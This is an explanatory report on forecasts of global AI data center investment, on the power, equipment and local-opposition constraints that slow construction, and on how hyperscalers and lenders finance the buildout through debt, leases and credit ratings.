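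In 2027, higher prices may account for more of the increase in spending. 金融界 reported that Moody's expects demand for AI computing to stay strong, but also expects chip shortages and limited electricity supply to make construction slower and more expensive. If spending and the cost of a gigawatt both rise by 25%, the companies will add no more capacity in 2027 than in 2026.

### How other forecasts compare

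S&P Global Ratings, Moody's main competitor, expects much higher spending. It expects six American companies to spend over $7 trillion on AI-related capital investment, including data centers, from 2025 through 2030 (Jones, 2026, *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*, Reuters). S&P's list includes the same companies as Moody's, except that SpaceX replaces CoreWeave.

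Bank of America's forecast is even higher. The bank expects worldwide data center spending to grow from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion in 2028 and $2.93 trillion in 2030. The 2030 figure alone nearly equals Moody's five-year total. ServerNews's coverage of the forecast doesn't include a total, but assuming steady growth between those years, spending from 2026 through 2030 would be about $10 trillion.

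Van Nieuwerburgh estimates $10.3 trillion for the United States alone, from 2025 through 2032. That averages about 3.6% of the country's annual economic output, which would make the buildout larger, relative to the economy, than the American canal, railroad, electrification or highway booms.

Even before Moody's published its report, some estimates were well above $3 trillion. In 2025 McKinsey projected that the capacity for training and running AI models could cost $5.2 trillion by 2030, or $3.7 trillion if demand is constrained.

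| Forecast | Amount | Years | Where | What it counts | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2025 | $5.2 trillion | To 2030 | World | Data center capacity for AI | About $1 trillion |
| Moody's, January 2026 | At least $3 trillion | 2026–2030 | World | Computing equipment, buildings and new power plants | $0.6 trillion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September 2026 | $10.3 trillion | 2025–2032 | United States | Computing equipment, buildings and power connections | $1.3 trillion |
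| S&P, October 2026 | More than $7 trillion | 2025–2030 | Six US companies | Data centers and other AI-related capex | $1.2 trillion |
| Bank of America, October 2026 | $1 trillion in 2026, rising to $2.93 trillion in 2030 | Single years | World | The whole data center market | About $2 trillion |

The averages for McKinsey and Bank of America are rough. McKinsey's assumes a five-year period, and the bank's uses the $10 trillion estimated above.

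Much of the spread between the estimates comes from the different years they cover. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate is $10.3 trillion over eight years. Five years at the same average rate would total $6.4 trillion, which removes about half of the gap with Moody's. His total also includes early spending on projects that open after 2032. The 183 gigawatts that he expects to open by then would cost $7.5 trillion at $41 billion per gigawatt, which leaves about $2.8 trillion for the later projects.

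Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast covers one country and S&P's covers six companies, yet both exceed Moody's total, which is meant to cover everyone. Adding China, Europe, the independent developers and the utilities to those two forecasts would widen the gap. Differences in the types of spending each forecaster counts matter less, or are harder to measure. For example, S&P's "other AI-related capex" could be a broad category, but Jones's report doesn't define it.

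#### S&P and the years after 2027

S&P's forecast differs from Moody's partly because it is newer. In spring 2026, S&P expected the five largest cloud companies to spend only about $750 billion on capex that year, rising to $1 trillion by 2029, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*. By August, it was forecasting more than $1.3 trillion "by 2027" in S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026). The wording is ambiguous, but S&P must mean spending in 2027 alone, because a running total would pass $1.3 trillion well before the end of that year. The newer forecast adds SpaceX, but that explains only part of the increase.

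Moody's estimate can be updated in a similar way. In November, Moody's forecast that the six companies would spend $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. If they then keep spending $1 trillion a year, they will have spent $4.8 trillion from 2026 through 2030. Subtracting roughly $400 billion for 2025 from S&P's $7 trillion leaves about $6.6 trillion for the same five years. The newer information therefore closes half of the gap between $3 trillion and $6.6 trillion, before counting any other company.

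The rest depends largely on spending after 2027. If S&P's six companies spend about $400 billion in 2025, $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, $4.5 trillion remains for the following three years, or $1.5 trillion a year. S&P's models generally assume that capex growth slows from 2028 as revenue picks up, according to *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026). But the companies would still have to keep spending more than in 2027, a year when S&P already expects them to spend more cash than they bring in.

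The agencies agree that spending will be very high in 2026 and 2027, but this is weak evidence about 2030 because they all rely on the companies' own plans, which rarely extend more than a year or two ahead. When Alphabet or Meta raises its budget, the agencies all raise their forecasts, and they would probably all lower them if the companies cut back.

#### Disagreement about how much the world will build

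Bank of America's estimate covers the same region and years as Moody's, so the $7 trillion gap between their totals is the clearest measure of real disagreement. Part of the gap still comes from a difference in scope. The bank's series starts at $275 billion in 2022, before the AI boom, so it includes a good deal of ordinary spending on servers and buildings. At that rate, such spending would account for about $1.4 trillion over five years.

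The difference in price per gigawatt accounts for less of the gap. Moody's total works out at $39 billion per gigawatt if companies add 77 gigawatts, the estimate based on the IEA's demand projections. At the bank's $49 billion, the same capacity would cost $3.8 trillion, $0.8 trillion more than Moody's total. The remaining $4.8 trillion or so, more than two-thirds of the gap, would pay for additional capacity and for replacing AI chips as they age. The bank's total would buy roughly 200 gigawatts if all of it went to new capacity.

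Van Nieuwerburgh also expects far more construction than the IEA's figures imply. The 183 gigawatts he expects to open in the United States by 2032 would use about 1,120 terawatt-hours a year at 70% of full power. The IEA projects that all the world's data centers, including existing ones, will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. Two more years of growth could explain some of the difference, but his figure covers only the United States. Both $10 trillion forecasts would require utilities and builders to deliver power and data centers much faster than the IEA thinks they can.

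## Can power, equipment and builders keep up?

Builders will probably finish far fewer data centers than companies have announced. Besides money, a data center needs permits, electricity, equipment and skilled workers, and a shortage of any one can leave the others idle. In *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026), the energy research firm Rystad Energy described capital as abundant and treated the pace of construction as the main uncertainty. Rystad reviewed the power needs of announced data centers project by project and judged that more than half of the announced capacity is unlikely to be built by 2035.

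Companies may still spend more than half of what they plan to, because some developers seek power at several sites for one project, and a company that can't build in one county may build in the next.

### Electricity

Before a large data center can connect to the grid, the utility has to check whether its lines and substations can carry the load, then build whatever is missing. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting to connect, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary, *IEA 2026 electricity report*. Most of the delay isn't specific to data centers, since solar farms, wind farms and batteries need connections too. The IEA estimated that annual grid investment must rise by about half by 2030, from roughly $400 billion. Moody's left transmission out of its $3 trillion estimate, so any of this grid investment that serves data centers is additional.

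A developer can avoid the wait by generating electricity on site, usually from gas. The grid has many power plants and can cover for one that breaks down, but a data center with its own plant needs spare turbines. A site that uses 500 megawatts could run on five 100-megawatt turbines if they never stopped. It needs a sixth to cover maintenance and a seventh in case another turbine fails during that maintenance. That is 40% more capacity than the site uses, within the IEA's range of 30% to 70%.

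Spare turbines cost little compared with computers. At a hypothetical $3 billion per gigawatt, the extra 40% would add $1.2 billion to a one-gigawatt site that costs about $41 billion. But turbines are hard to get. Manufacturers' order books are full for three years, according to Rystad, and orders for turbines to power data centers rose 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Buying spares for one site also leaves fewer turbines for others.

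Moody's assumed that new combined-cycle gas turbines would meet half of the additional power demand through 2030. With a three-year wait, a turbine ordered now would arrive at the end of 2029, so the assumption can hold only if utilities and developers have already ordered most of the turbines.

On-site plants will help, but they can't replace the grid. Eco-Business reported an IEA estimate that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity could be supplying data centers worldwide. If owners build 30% to 70% more capacity than they need, those plants would support only about 9 to 21 gigawatts of data centers. The IEA's demand forecast implies roughly 77 gigawatts of new capacity by 2030.

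A data center can also sit beside a power plant that serves the grid. On 18 December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in northern Virginia and much of the eastern United States, to write transparent rules for serving AI data centers and other large users next to power plants. In *Perspectiva de 2026* (2026), the Portuguese edition of its outlook, Moody's expected the order to encourage independent power producers to invest in the region. Clear rules make contracts easier to sign, and a site next to a plant needs fewer new lines. But a data center that takes the output of an existing plant leaves less power for other users, so the order adds to supply only if it leads companies to build new plants.

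Many developers are moving to places with electricity to spare. New AI campuses typically need more than 500 megawatts, and Moody's noted that developers usually put them far from cities, where they can get power quickly and meet little opposition. But a remote building may be harder to reuse if the first tenant leaves. Bitcoin miners have gone into the data center business because they already have grid connections. In Europe, developers who can't get enough power in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin have expanded into the Nordic countries and southern Europe.

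### Shortages in late 2026

Some of these alternatives are now filling up too. In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the IEA found that planned data centers in Texas, northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can support, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The IEA doesn't expect developers to build them all. In some of the main growth markets, the planned projects would need more power than the market's current peak demand, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026).

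The IEA counted 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). They average about 540 megawatts, and together they would draw roughly as much power as the United Kingdom does at peak demand.

The IEA also described shortages of power equipment, memory chips and chip packaging, the manufacturing step that joins a processor to its memory.

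Waits for power equipment are long. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a vendor's blog post, gives waits of 128 to 144 weeks for large transformers and 45 to 80 weeks for switchgear, which controls electric current and cuts it off when there is a fault. A large transformer ordered in December 2026 would then arrive between spring and fall 2029. Introl also reports that the construction industry is short 439,000 workers. These figures are secondhand, so they are only a rough guide.

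Rystad reported that transformer makers added 86 gigavolt-amperes of capacity in 2025 (a gigavolt-ampere is close to a gigawatt). It expected annual additions to rise toward 160 through 2028. Moody's described copper miners and makers of power and cooling equipment as more cautious. Their caution is reasonable because a new mine or factory takes years to pay for itself, and orders could fall before then.

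### Local opposition and incentives

American residents have also stopped or slowed many projects over concerns such as electricity bills, water and noise. The research group Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects blocked or delayed by local opposition in the first quarter of 2026, worth about $130 billion, according to its *Q1 2026* (2026). It counted another 45, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The affected projects in all of 2025 were worth $156 billion, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*.

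Data Center Watch counts delayed projects along with canceled ones, so the title of Uko's *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (2026) overstates the damage. Some of the projects will still open, and TechRadar reported that developers have begun to sue and have had some early victories.

The number of active opposition groups had risen from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, Fortune (2026) reported in June, so the lower total in the second quarter doesn't show that opposition is fading. Local governments have also begun to restrict data centers before anyone proposes one, and the total can't include projects that were never proposed. Boise, Idaho, had no applications for very large data centers when it imposed a moratorium on them in November.

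Most of the restrictions are temporary pauses that give officials time to write rules. The examples below come mainly from *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) and *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

| Place | Date in 2026 | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Superior, Wisconsin | 16 June | One-year moratorium |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 30 June | 18-month pause on new construction |
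| New York State | 14 July | Pause on permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more, for up to one year |
| Harpersville, Alabama | 3 August | Six-month moratorium |
| Independence County, Arkansas | 10 August | Moratorium through 2031 |
| Woodford County, Kentucky | September | Permanent ban |
| Memphis, Tennessee | 20 October | 135-day pause |
| Edmond, Oklahoma | 9 November | Existing moratorium extended to 30 June 2027 |

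New York had the first statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centers, according to Jackson and Bernard (2026) in *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium*. By the end of March, legislators in 14 states had proposed one, and Maine came within a single House vote of a ban. But governors and state lawmakers have been reluctant to follow New York, Aton (2026) reported in August in *Coming to a county near you*. By then, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

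Texas may matter more than New York, because so many developers have gone there for land and power. Data Center Watch reported that Governor Greg Abbott ordered a statewide pause on grid connections and an audit. *Data Centers: Weekly Briefing* (Urbano, 2026) reported that Prince William County, in northern Virginia, moved to end "by-right" development, which lets a developer build on suitably zoned land without special approval.

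Voters have mostly sided with the opponents. By 4 November they had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers and chosen tighter control in 46 of them, Greenwood reported, citing the election site Ballotpedia. These votes probably overstate national opposition, because measures are more likely to reach the ballot where residents are already angry.

Restrictions can also spread to neighboring communities. Superior adopted restrictions after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in Hermantown, across the border in Minnesota. Harpersville did so after developers approached nearby towns. A company turned away by one community may therefore find that the next one has restricted data centers too.

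Other governments are competing to attract data centers. Moody's listed Brazil's ReData tax regime, Mexico's Plan México, Chile's national data center plan and Argentina's RIGI investment regime. It also said that Canada's federal and provincial governments had become more supportive. President Trump also favors construction, and said that communities opposing it "want to end up being backwards and poor", according to Uko.

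Latin America can take little of the construction that other places reject. Moody's put the region's installed computing load at 1.36 gigawatts in 2025, with almost 1 gigawatt more under construction, or about 1% of the new capacity the world is likely to need by 2030. Weak grids and water shortages in Santiago and Querétaro could delay even these projects.

### Late buildings and higher rents

A developer usually collects no rent until a building is complete, but pays interest on the construction loan from the start. Under a traditional lease, a building without electricity doesn't count as complete. The developer therefore loses rent when the utility is late, a delay it has little control over.

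When a tenant waives the power requirement, rent can start once the building is ready. A 100-megawatt building at $160 per kilowatt per month, the middle of northern Virginia's 2025 range, costs $16 million a month. If electricity arrives six months late, the tenant pays $96 million for a building it can't use. Without the waiver, the developer would lose that rent. (This example is not from Moody's.) Even with the waiver, the developer bears the cost of late construction unless the tenant has agreed to share the risk or the contractor has to pay for delays. Moody's expected many of the fast-track buildings to be late, even with crews working double shifts and developers ordering key equipment early.

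Tenants accept these terms because computers cost far more than space. Epoch AI estimates that hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt of server power, so the hardware for a 100-megawatt building would cost $3 billion, or about $62 million a month over four years. The rise in northern Virginia rents added about $3 million a month at the middle of the range. Leaving the hardware idle for one month would therefore waste about as much money as 21 months of the rent increase. A tenant with chips on order has good reason to take a late or expensive building instead of starting again with another developer.

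Rents in northern Virginia rose from $110–150 per kilowatt per month in 2024 to $130–190 in 2025, an increase of 18% at the bottom of the range and 27% at the top, after an average rise of 13.5% the year before. In Atlanta, average rents rose almost 39% between 2023 and 2025. Rent under an existing lease usually rises by only 2% to 3.5% a year. A tenant who signed at $130 in 2024 would have paid about $133–135 in 2025, when a new tenant was paying around $160.

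Moody's data end in 2025. Rents probably rose again in 2026, because Moody's didn't expect the additional supply of materials and equipment to hold down prices that year. For illustration, another increase of the same size would bring the range to about $153–241.

### Do shortages reduce spending?

So far, shortages have delayed data centers and made them more expensive without reducing total spending. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 data centers that developers planned to finish that year, with 16 gigawatts of demand. It expected 30% to 50% of them to be late (Hiar 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). If the late projects are of average size, they represent 5 to 8 gigawatts, or roughly $200–330 billion of investment at $41 billion per gigawatt.

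Sightline may have been too optimistic. It found no sign of construction for up to 11 of the 16 gigawatts, and a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). A project started in March 2026 would normally open between March and September 2027, so as much as two-thirds of the capacity could open after 2026. Some developers, however, may have begun work that Sightline couldn't see.

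Yet Moody's raised its forecast for the six companies' 2026 spending by 60% over the same year. A company can keep buying chips for buildings that are ready while its other buildings still lack power. The largest companies may also be getting equipment and space before smaller ones, as Alphabet's faster deliveries suggest.

Introl reported that American data center construction had fallen for the first time in five years, but Vincent (2026), in *Reports*, described new research in August showing that construction was still accelerating despite limits on power and labor.

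Delays within the five years have little effect on Moody's total. A data center that opens in 2027 instead of 2026 still counts toward the $3 trillion. Spending drops out only if a company cancels a project without replacing it, or if a delay pushes the spending past 2030. Local opposition could eventually cause more cancellations, particularly if Texas and other large markets restrict construction at the same time.

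However, a gigawatt costs 11% to 34% more than before, depending on the estimate, so companies could build 10% to 25% less capacity and still spend the same amount.

The IEA's November forecast also suggests a higher price per gigawatt than Moody's. The agency expects $4 trillion of investment by 2030, while electricity use roughly doubles to 1,000 terawatt-hours. If the additional data centers ran at 70% of full power, they would need about 84 gigawatts of capacity. That works out at $48 billion per gigawatt, compared with $39 billion for Moody's forecast. The IEA may be counting more kinds of spending, so price may not explain the whole difference.

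Shortages are a more serious problem for the forecasts near $10 trillion. If the world adds only the 77 gigawatts that the IEA's demand forecast implies, spending $10 trillion by 2030 would come to $130 billion per gigawatt, including replacement chips. That is more than three times Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for a new AI campus.

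## How much can the technology companies pay themselves?

The six companies Moody's follows can pay for about four-fifths of their 2026 capital spending with cash from their businesses. Moody's expects them to spend $800 billion. In the 12 months to June they generated $644 billion after paying dividends, 金融界 reported, which leaves $156 billion to raise from other sources.

That gap is approximate because the periods differ. Cash flow has probably grown since June, which would narrow it, but the companies also spend cash on acquisitions and share buybacks, which would widen it. The gap is also a combined total for six companies. Oracle can't use Microsoft's spare cash, so if any of the six has a surplus, the others need to raise more than $156 billion.

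The gap will probably widen in 2027, when Moody's expects the six to spend more than $1 trillion. If their cash flow rose by 25%, as fast as their spending, it would reach $805 billion and leave about $195 billion uncovered. Over the two years they would need roughly $350 billion from outside, a fifth of their capital spending. If cash flow didn't grow at all, they would need more than $350 billion in 2027 alone. (These projections are not from Moody's.)

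### From cash to debt

Until recently the largest technology companies had little need to borrow. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have historically had much less debt, relative to their assets, than other American companies. Software costs little to copy, so sales brought in far more cash than the companies needed to spend on equipment. AI services, however, need chips and buildings before they can earn anything.

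A company that runs short of cash can also sell new shares. Aldasoro and colleagues thought this was a poor way to pay for data centers, because AI share prices swing widely and new shares dilute the existing owners. Debt spreads the cost over the years in which a data center earns money, which suits the buildings better than the short-lived chips. The companies have both borrowed and sold shares, and S&P lists share sales among their sources of money, according to Gibson.

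Free cash flow, the cash from a company's operations minus its capital expenditure, shows whether it still covers its own spending. In July, Amazon's free cash flow was barely positive and Oracle's was negative, according to *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026). Alphabet's was negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter, Rijo reported. Its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion, so its operations must have brought in about $42 billion.

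Alphabet still made a profit. When a company buys a server, it pays at once, but its accountants spread the cost over the years the server is in use. A company expanding quickly can therefore report healthy profits while borrowing to pay its suppliers.

S&P Global Ratings expects free operating cash flow to be negative in both 2026 and 2027 at all six companies on its list, which has SpaceX in place of CoreWeave. If S&P is right, none of the five largest hyperscalers will in either year cover its spending with the cash it generates. S&P's outlook also seems to have worsened. In the spring it expected the companies' cash flow to start recovering in 2027 or 2028, according to The DESK, but by August it didn't project a recovery until 2029.

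### Borrowing in the bond market

American hyperscalers issued $115 billion of debt in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $70 billion in all of 2025, according to S&P figures in The DESK. The first-quarter debt would cover nearly three-quarters of the $156 billion gap, so the companies were probably also borrowing for later years. The surge made American technology the world's largest source of new corporate debt that quarter, with 19% of all debt issued by nonfinancial companies.

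Alphabet raised $31.5 billion in a bond sale that included bonds in sterling and Swiss francs. Bankers took the choice of currencies as a sign that hyperscalers were already nervous about how much they would have to borrow, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). A company that sells all its bonds in dollars may eventually have to offer higher interest rates to attract enough buyers.

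S&P's totals cover only what the technology companies borrow directly, not the debt of special-purpose vehicles, which are companies set up to own one project and borrow against it. The vehicle behind Hyperion, Meta's data center in Louisiana, raised $27.3 billion of debt, equal to more than a third of the hyperscalers' direct borrowing in 2025.

Investors have become choosier about whom they lend to. In July the price of five-year credit default swaps on Oracle, which pay out if the company defaults, reached a record high, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026). Traders were trying to work out whether cheap Chinese AI models would make renting out computing less profitable. By October the bonds of CoreWeave and similar companies had fallen to what Jones called "increasingly stressed levels".

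### Why a signed lease is missing from the balance sheet

Hyperscalers also promise to rent data centers that other companies borrow money to build. Under American accounting rules, a lease appears on the tenant's balance sheet (the list of what a company owns and owes) only after the tenant takes over the building.

1. The hyperscaler signs the lease, often before construction starts. The contract is binding, but the landlord hasn't provided anything yet, so the hyperscaler records no liability.
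2. While it waits, the hyperscaler reports the future rent in a footnote. Alphabet's footnote gave $23.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and $42.6 billion in the third, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Moody’s flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center*. Those leases were due to start between 2025 and 2031 and had terms of one to 25 years.
3. When the lease begins and the hyperscaler gains control of the building, it records the rent it has promised as a liability. It also records an asset, the right to use the building.
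4. Moody's adds the liability to the company's debt and counts the rent as part of its interest expense.

The liability is smaller than the total rent because money due in ten years is worth less than money due today. The 100-megawatt building in northern Virginia rents for $16 million a month, which comes to about $2.9 billion over 15 years. At an interest rate of 5%, the tenant would record a liability of about $2 billion.

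If the tenant signs for only four years, with options to renew, the liability for the same building is about $0.7 billion. In *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), Moody's wrote that American data center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but AI is shortening them to match the four to six years the computing equipment lasts. A month earlier, Moody's said that initial leases increasingly run beyond 15 years. Both trends are possible, because a lender who won't rely on renewal can ask for either a long lease or a guarantee from the tenant.

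The usual guarantee is a residual value guarantee. If the tenant leaves and the building is worth less than an agreed amount, the tenant pays part or all of the difference.

Under accounting rules, a tenant's recorded liabilities can leave out both the rent for a renewal period and the guarantee. The tenant counts the rent only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's interprets as a chance of more than 70%. It records a payment under the guarantee only if one is "probable". If a company has a 60% chance of renewing, that is too low to include the later rent, and the 40% chance of leaving is too low to include the guarantee. Yet the company will either stay and pay rent or leave and perhaps owe compensation. Meta recorded no liability for its guarantees on Hyperion, whose combined threshold starts at about $28 billion.

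Moody's didn't accuse the companies of breaking the rules. The hyperscalers won't take over some of the buildings for two or three years. They would decide whether to renew the leases several years after that, when they also have to decide whether to buy new chips, so they can reasonably say they don't know what they will do. David Gonzales, one of the two Moody's analysts who wrote the report, told Fortune that the leases were "yet to be on the balance sheet" and that the companies hadn't avoided a liability through clever structuring.

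### How much have they promised?

At the end of 2025 the five largest hyperscalers had promised $969 billion in future rent, about twice as much as a year earlier, including $662 billion for leases that had not begun. These leases and the companies' other commitments grew very quickly in the first half of 2026, according to *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍，飙升至2.8万亿美元*, 杨's article about a September report from Moody's.

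| Five largest hyperscalers | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | $662 billion | More than $1 trillion |
| Purchase commitments | $528 billion | $1.57 trillion |
| Guarantees | $51 billion | $137 billion |
| Total | About $1.24 trillion | About $2.8 trillion |
| Adjusted debt | About $586 billion | About $770 billion |

Adjusted debt, a Moody's measure, is what a company has borrowed plus leases that have begun and some other obligations. Moody's said that the $662 billion equaled 113% of adjusted debt, which implies adjusted debt of $586 billion, as shown in the table. As Moody's acknowledged, the comparison exaggerates the effect on future debt because the rent is not discounted. If discounting reduced the rent by 30%, as it does for the 15-year lease in northern Virginia, the leases would add about 80% to adjusted debt.

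The $2.8 trillion is up from $350 billion in 2023, according to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026), but it shouldn't all be counted as debt. More than half is purchase commitments, such as orders for chips, which give the buyer something in return, and guarantees cost money only if something goes wrong. Much of the money for purchases is also already in the forecasts of capital spending. If Microsoft signs a contract to buy $10 billion of servers in 2027, that sum is both a commitment now and part of its capital spending for 2027, so adding commitments to the forecasts would count it twice.

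Leases are closer to debt, because the tenant has to pay the rent whether or not it has customers for the computing. Spread evenly over 15 years, $1 trillion of rent would be $67 billion a year, or about a tenth of the six companies' recent cash flow. The five can afford that as a group, but they will be less able to cut costs if demand for AI falls. A tenant also can't sell the building or borrow against it.

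The press has sometimes described these commitments as hidden debt. Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants* reports that in July the Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted $1.65 trillion of off-balance-sheet liabilities at five technology companies, more than their $1.35 trillion of reported debt. In *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, a blog post for a company that sells financial software, Leung (2026) reproduced the $1.65 trillion total from public filings. It comprised $821 billion of leases that had not begun and $829 billion of purchase and construction commitments. Leung found only $430 billion of actual borrowing.

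Leung is right that the companies disclose these amounts and that some of the contracts spread payments over as long as 30 years. But the rapid growth of these amounts still matters to lenders. Alphabet's next filing alone raised Leung's total by almost $500 billion, to $2.14 trillion.

Two other counts are slightly higher than Moody's because they cover seven companies. The rating agency KBRA (2026) added the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom to the same five hyperscalers and found about $3.2 trillion, up from $575 billion at the end of 2024. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve put the commitments of seven companies at about $3 trillion in November. That number matches Moody's forecast of data center investment only by coincidence, because the Fed counted contracts that these seven companies have already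 signed, including payments due long after 2030.

### How the rating agencies treat these promises

Moody's normally adds a lease to a company's debt when the lease begins. In February it warned that it might also add the likely cost of renewals or guarantees, even where accounting rules don't require a company to record them. Gonzales told IFR that the accounting for Meta's deal was "not in line with the expected economics". Moody's said it would judge such deals one at a time.

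S&P was more lenient about Hyperion. It added nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee, because an independent appraiser valued the data center at well above the guaranteed amount. That valuation is weak protection, because Meta is most likely to leave if demand for AI computing collapses, which would also lower the data center's value. S&P said it might change its treatment later. By the spring it had begun to add obligations that "behave like debt" to hyperscalers' borrowing, according to The DESK, though it too assessed each guarantee separately.

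S&P then compares the adjusted debt with a company's EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) and considers a downgrade if the debt rises above a certain multiple of it. According to Nangle's Financial Times article *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* (2026), Microsoft can have debt and similar commitments worth only about one year of EBITDA before it puts its AAA rating at risk. Oracle can have 4.5 years' worth because S&P already rates it much lower.

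A high multiple also makes a company more sensitive to disappointing earnings. If EBITDA comes in $10 billion below forecast, the debt Oracle can have without crossing its threshold falls by $45 billion, compared with $10 billion for Microsoft.

EBITDA is a generous measure for companies that own a lot of chips because it excludes depreciation, the accounting charge for equipment wearing out or becoming obsolete. The companies will still need cash to replace that equipment.

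The table compares the two agencies' ratings. On S&P's scale, BBB- is the lowest investment-grade rating, equivalent to Baa3 at Moody's.

| Company | Moody's, February 2026 | S&P, mid-2026 | Room under S&P's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Aaa | AAA | Threshold of about 1 times EBITDA |
| Alphabet | Aa2 | AA+ | A great deal |
| Meta | Aa3 | AA- | Less than in the past |
| Amazon | A1 | AA | On course to cross its threshold by 2027 |
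| Oracle | Baa2 | BBB- | Threshold of 4.5 times EBITDA |

Amazon could avoid crossing its threshold by earning more or spending less. Even if it did cross, S&P's rating committee could leave the company's rating unchanged. A cut of a step or two would do Amazon little harm. Moody's already rated it two steps lower than S&P did, though with a positive outlook in February.

#### Oracle's downgrade

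Oracle has much less room for error. On 9 July S&P cut its rating from BBB to BBB-, one step above speculative grade, or "junk". The previous outlook had been negative, but S&P gave the new rating a stable outlook, according to Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026), so S&P didn't expect to cut it again soon.

S&P's reasons for cutting Oracle's long-term credit rating to BBB- included the company's growing need for capital spending, its uncertain path to profit and its dependence on a few customers, according to Caixin's *标普下调甲骨文长期发行人信用评级至BBB-* (2026). Quirke reported that S&P admitted it had underestimated how much Oracle would need to invest. S&P now expected Oracle to spend about $42 billion more than its operations bring in during the financial year ending in May 2027, nearly double its earlier forecast.

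Oracle had $638 billion in signed contracts for future revenue, and S&P estimated that about half of it depended on OpenAI. Oracle has made long commitments for buildings and equipment to serve OpenAI, and it would still owe its landlords and suppliers in full if OpenAI paid late or bought less.

Another cut to Oracle's credit rating would affect many investors. Oracle has about $117 billion of dollar bonds that qualify for bond indexes, according to Nangle. If Oracle lost its investment-grade rating, funds that track investment-grade indexes would have to sell those bonds, and Oracle would have to pay more for new loans just when it needs them.

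Some observers think Oracle's rating is already too high. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* that bond investors were pricing its debt closer to junk. In *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, Koharki (2026) agreed that agencies can give a company time to prove its business model, but argued that the figures must also make sense. Market prices can overreact, and S&P says its ratings take a longer view. Still, S&P has just doubled its estimate of Oracle's cash shortfall, so investors have good reason to doubt the new estimate too.

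#### S&P's warning in October

On 19 October Mark Habib, S&P's global head for digital infrastructure, said it was "safe to assume" that hyperscalers had more debt than S&P could see. Some liabilities arise in deals that the hyperscalers don't report and S&P doesn't rate. For example, a hyperscaler may in effect guarantee the construction of a data center or the debts of a smaller AI company. S&P had no estimate of the total.

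Jones reported that Habib nevertheless saw no need to change any ratings. Habib considered disappointing profits a bigger risk than unseen debt. S&P might reconsider the ratings, Habib said, if the spending became unsustainable, perhaps because the companies raised it again or competition reduced their revenue.

The two positions are compatible for Alphabet, which could take on a lot more debt without crossing its threshold. They are harder to reconcile for Oracle, because S&P can't be sure how close Oracle's debt is to 4.5 times EBITDA without knowing what Oracle owes.

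S&P also knows little about the returns on this spending. It noted that the six hyperscalers on its list "don't quantify their returns on investment on AI", and Nangle pointed out that S&P's forecasts assume the investments will pay off. The ratings therefore depend on fast growth in earnings, which S&P can check only as the companies report their results.

By 1 December, according to 金融界, Moody's expected most of the technology giants to be able to take on more debt and thought that more of the risk would pass to the banks, private credit funds and other investors that finance data centers. For example, a hyperscaler with a four-year lease can leave when it ends, even though its landlord may still owe most of the construction loan.

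## How do lenders finance a data center building?

Lenders that finance a data center building rely mainly on its lease. The developer signs a tenant, borrows from banks to build, and replaces the bank loan with longer-term debt once the tenant is paying rent. If the lease lasts long enough to repay the debt, the lender depends mostly on the tenant's credit. If the lease ends sooner, the lender also depends on what the building will be worth to another tenant or buyer at that point.

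These loans cover the building and its power connections. The tenant normally buys the computers and finances them separately.

### From the lease to the construction loan

A typical project goes through four steps.

1. The developer sets up a special-purpose vehicle, which holds the land, signs the contracts and borrows the money. If the project fails, the lenders can take the data center but have little or no claim on the developer's other property.
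2. The vehicle signs a tenant. Hyperscalers often accept "triple-net" leases, under which the tenant pays for property taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as rent, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026) explains. Nearly all of the rent can then go toward repaying debt.
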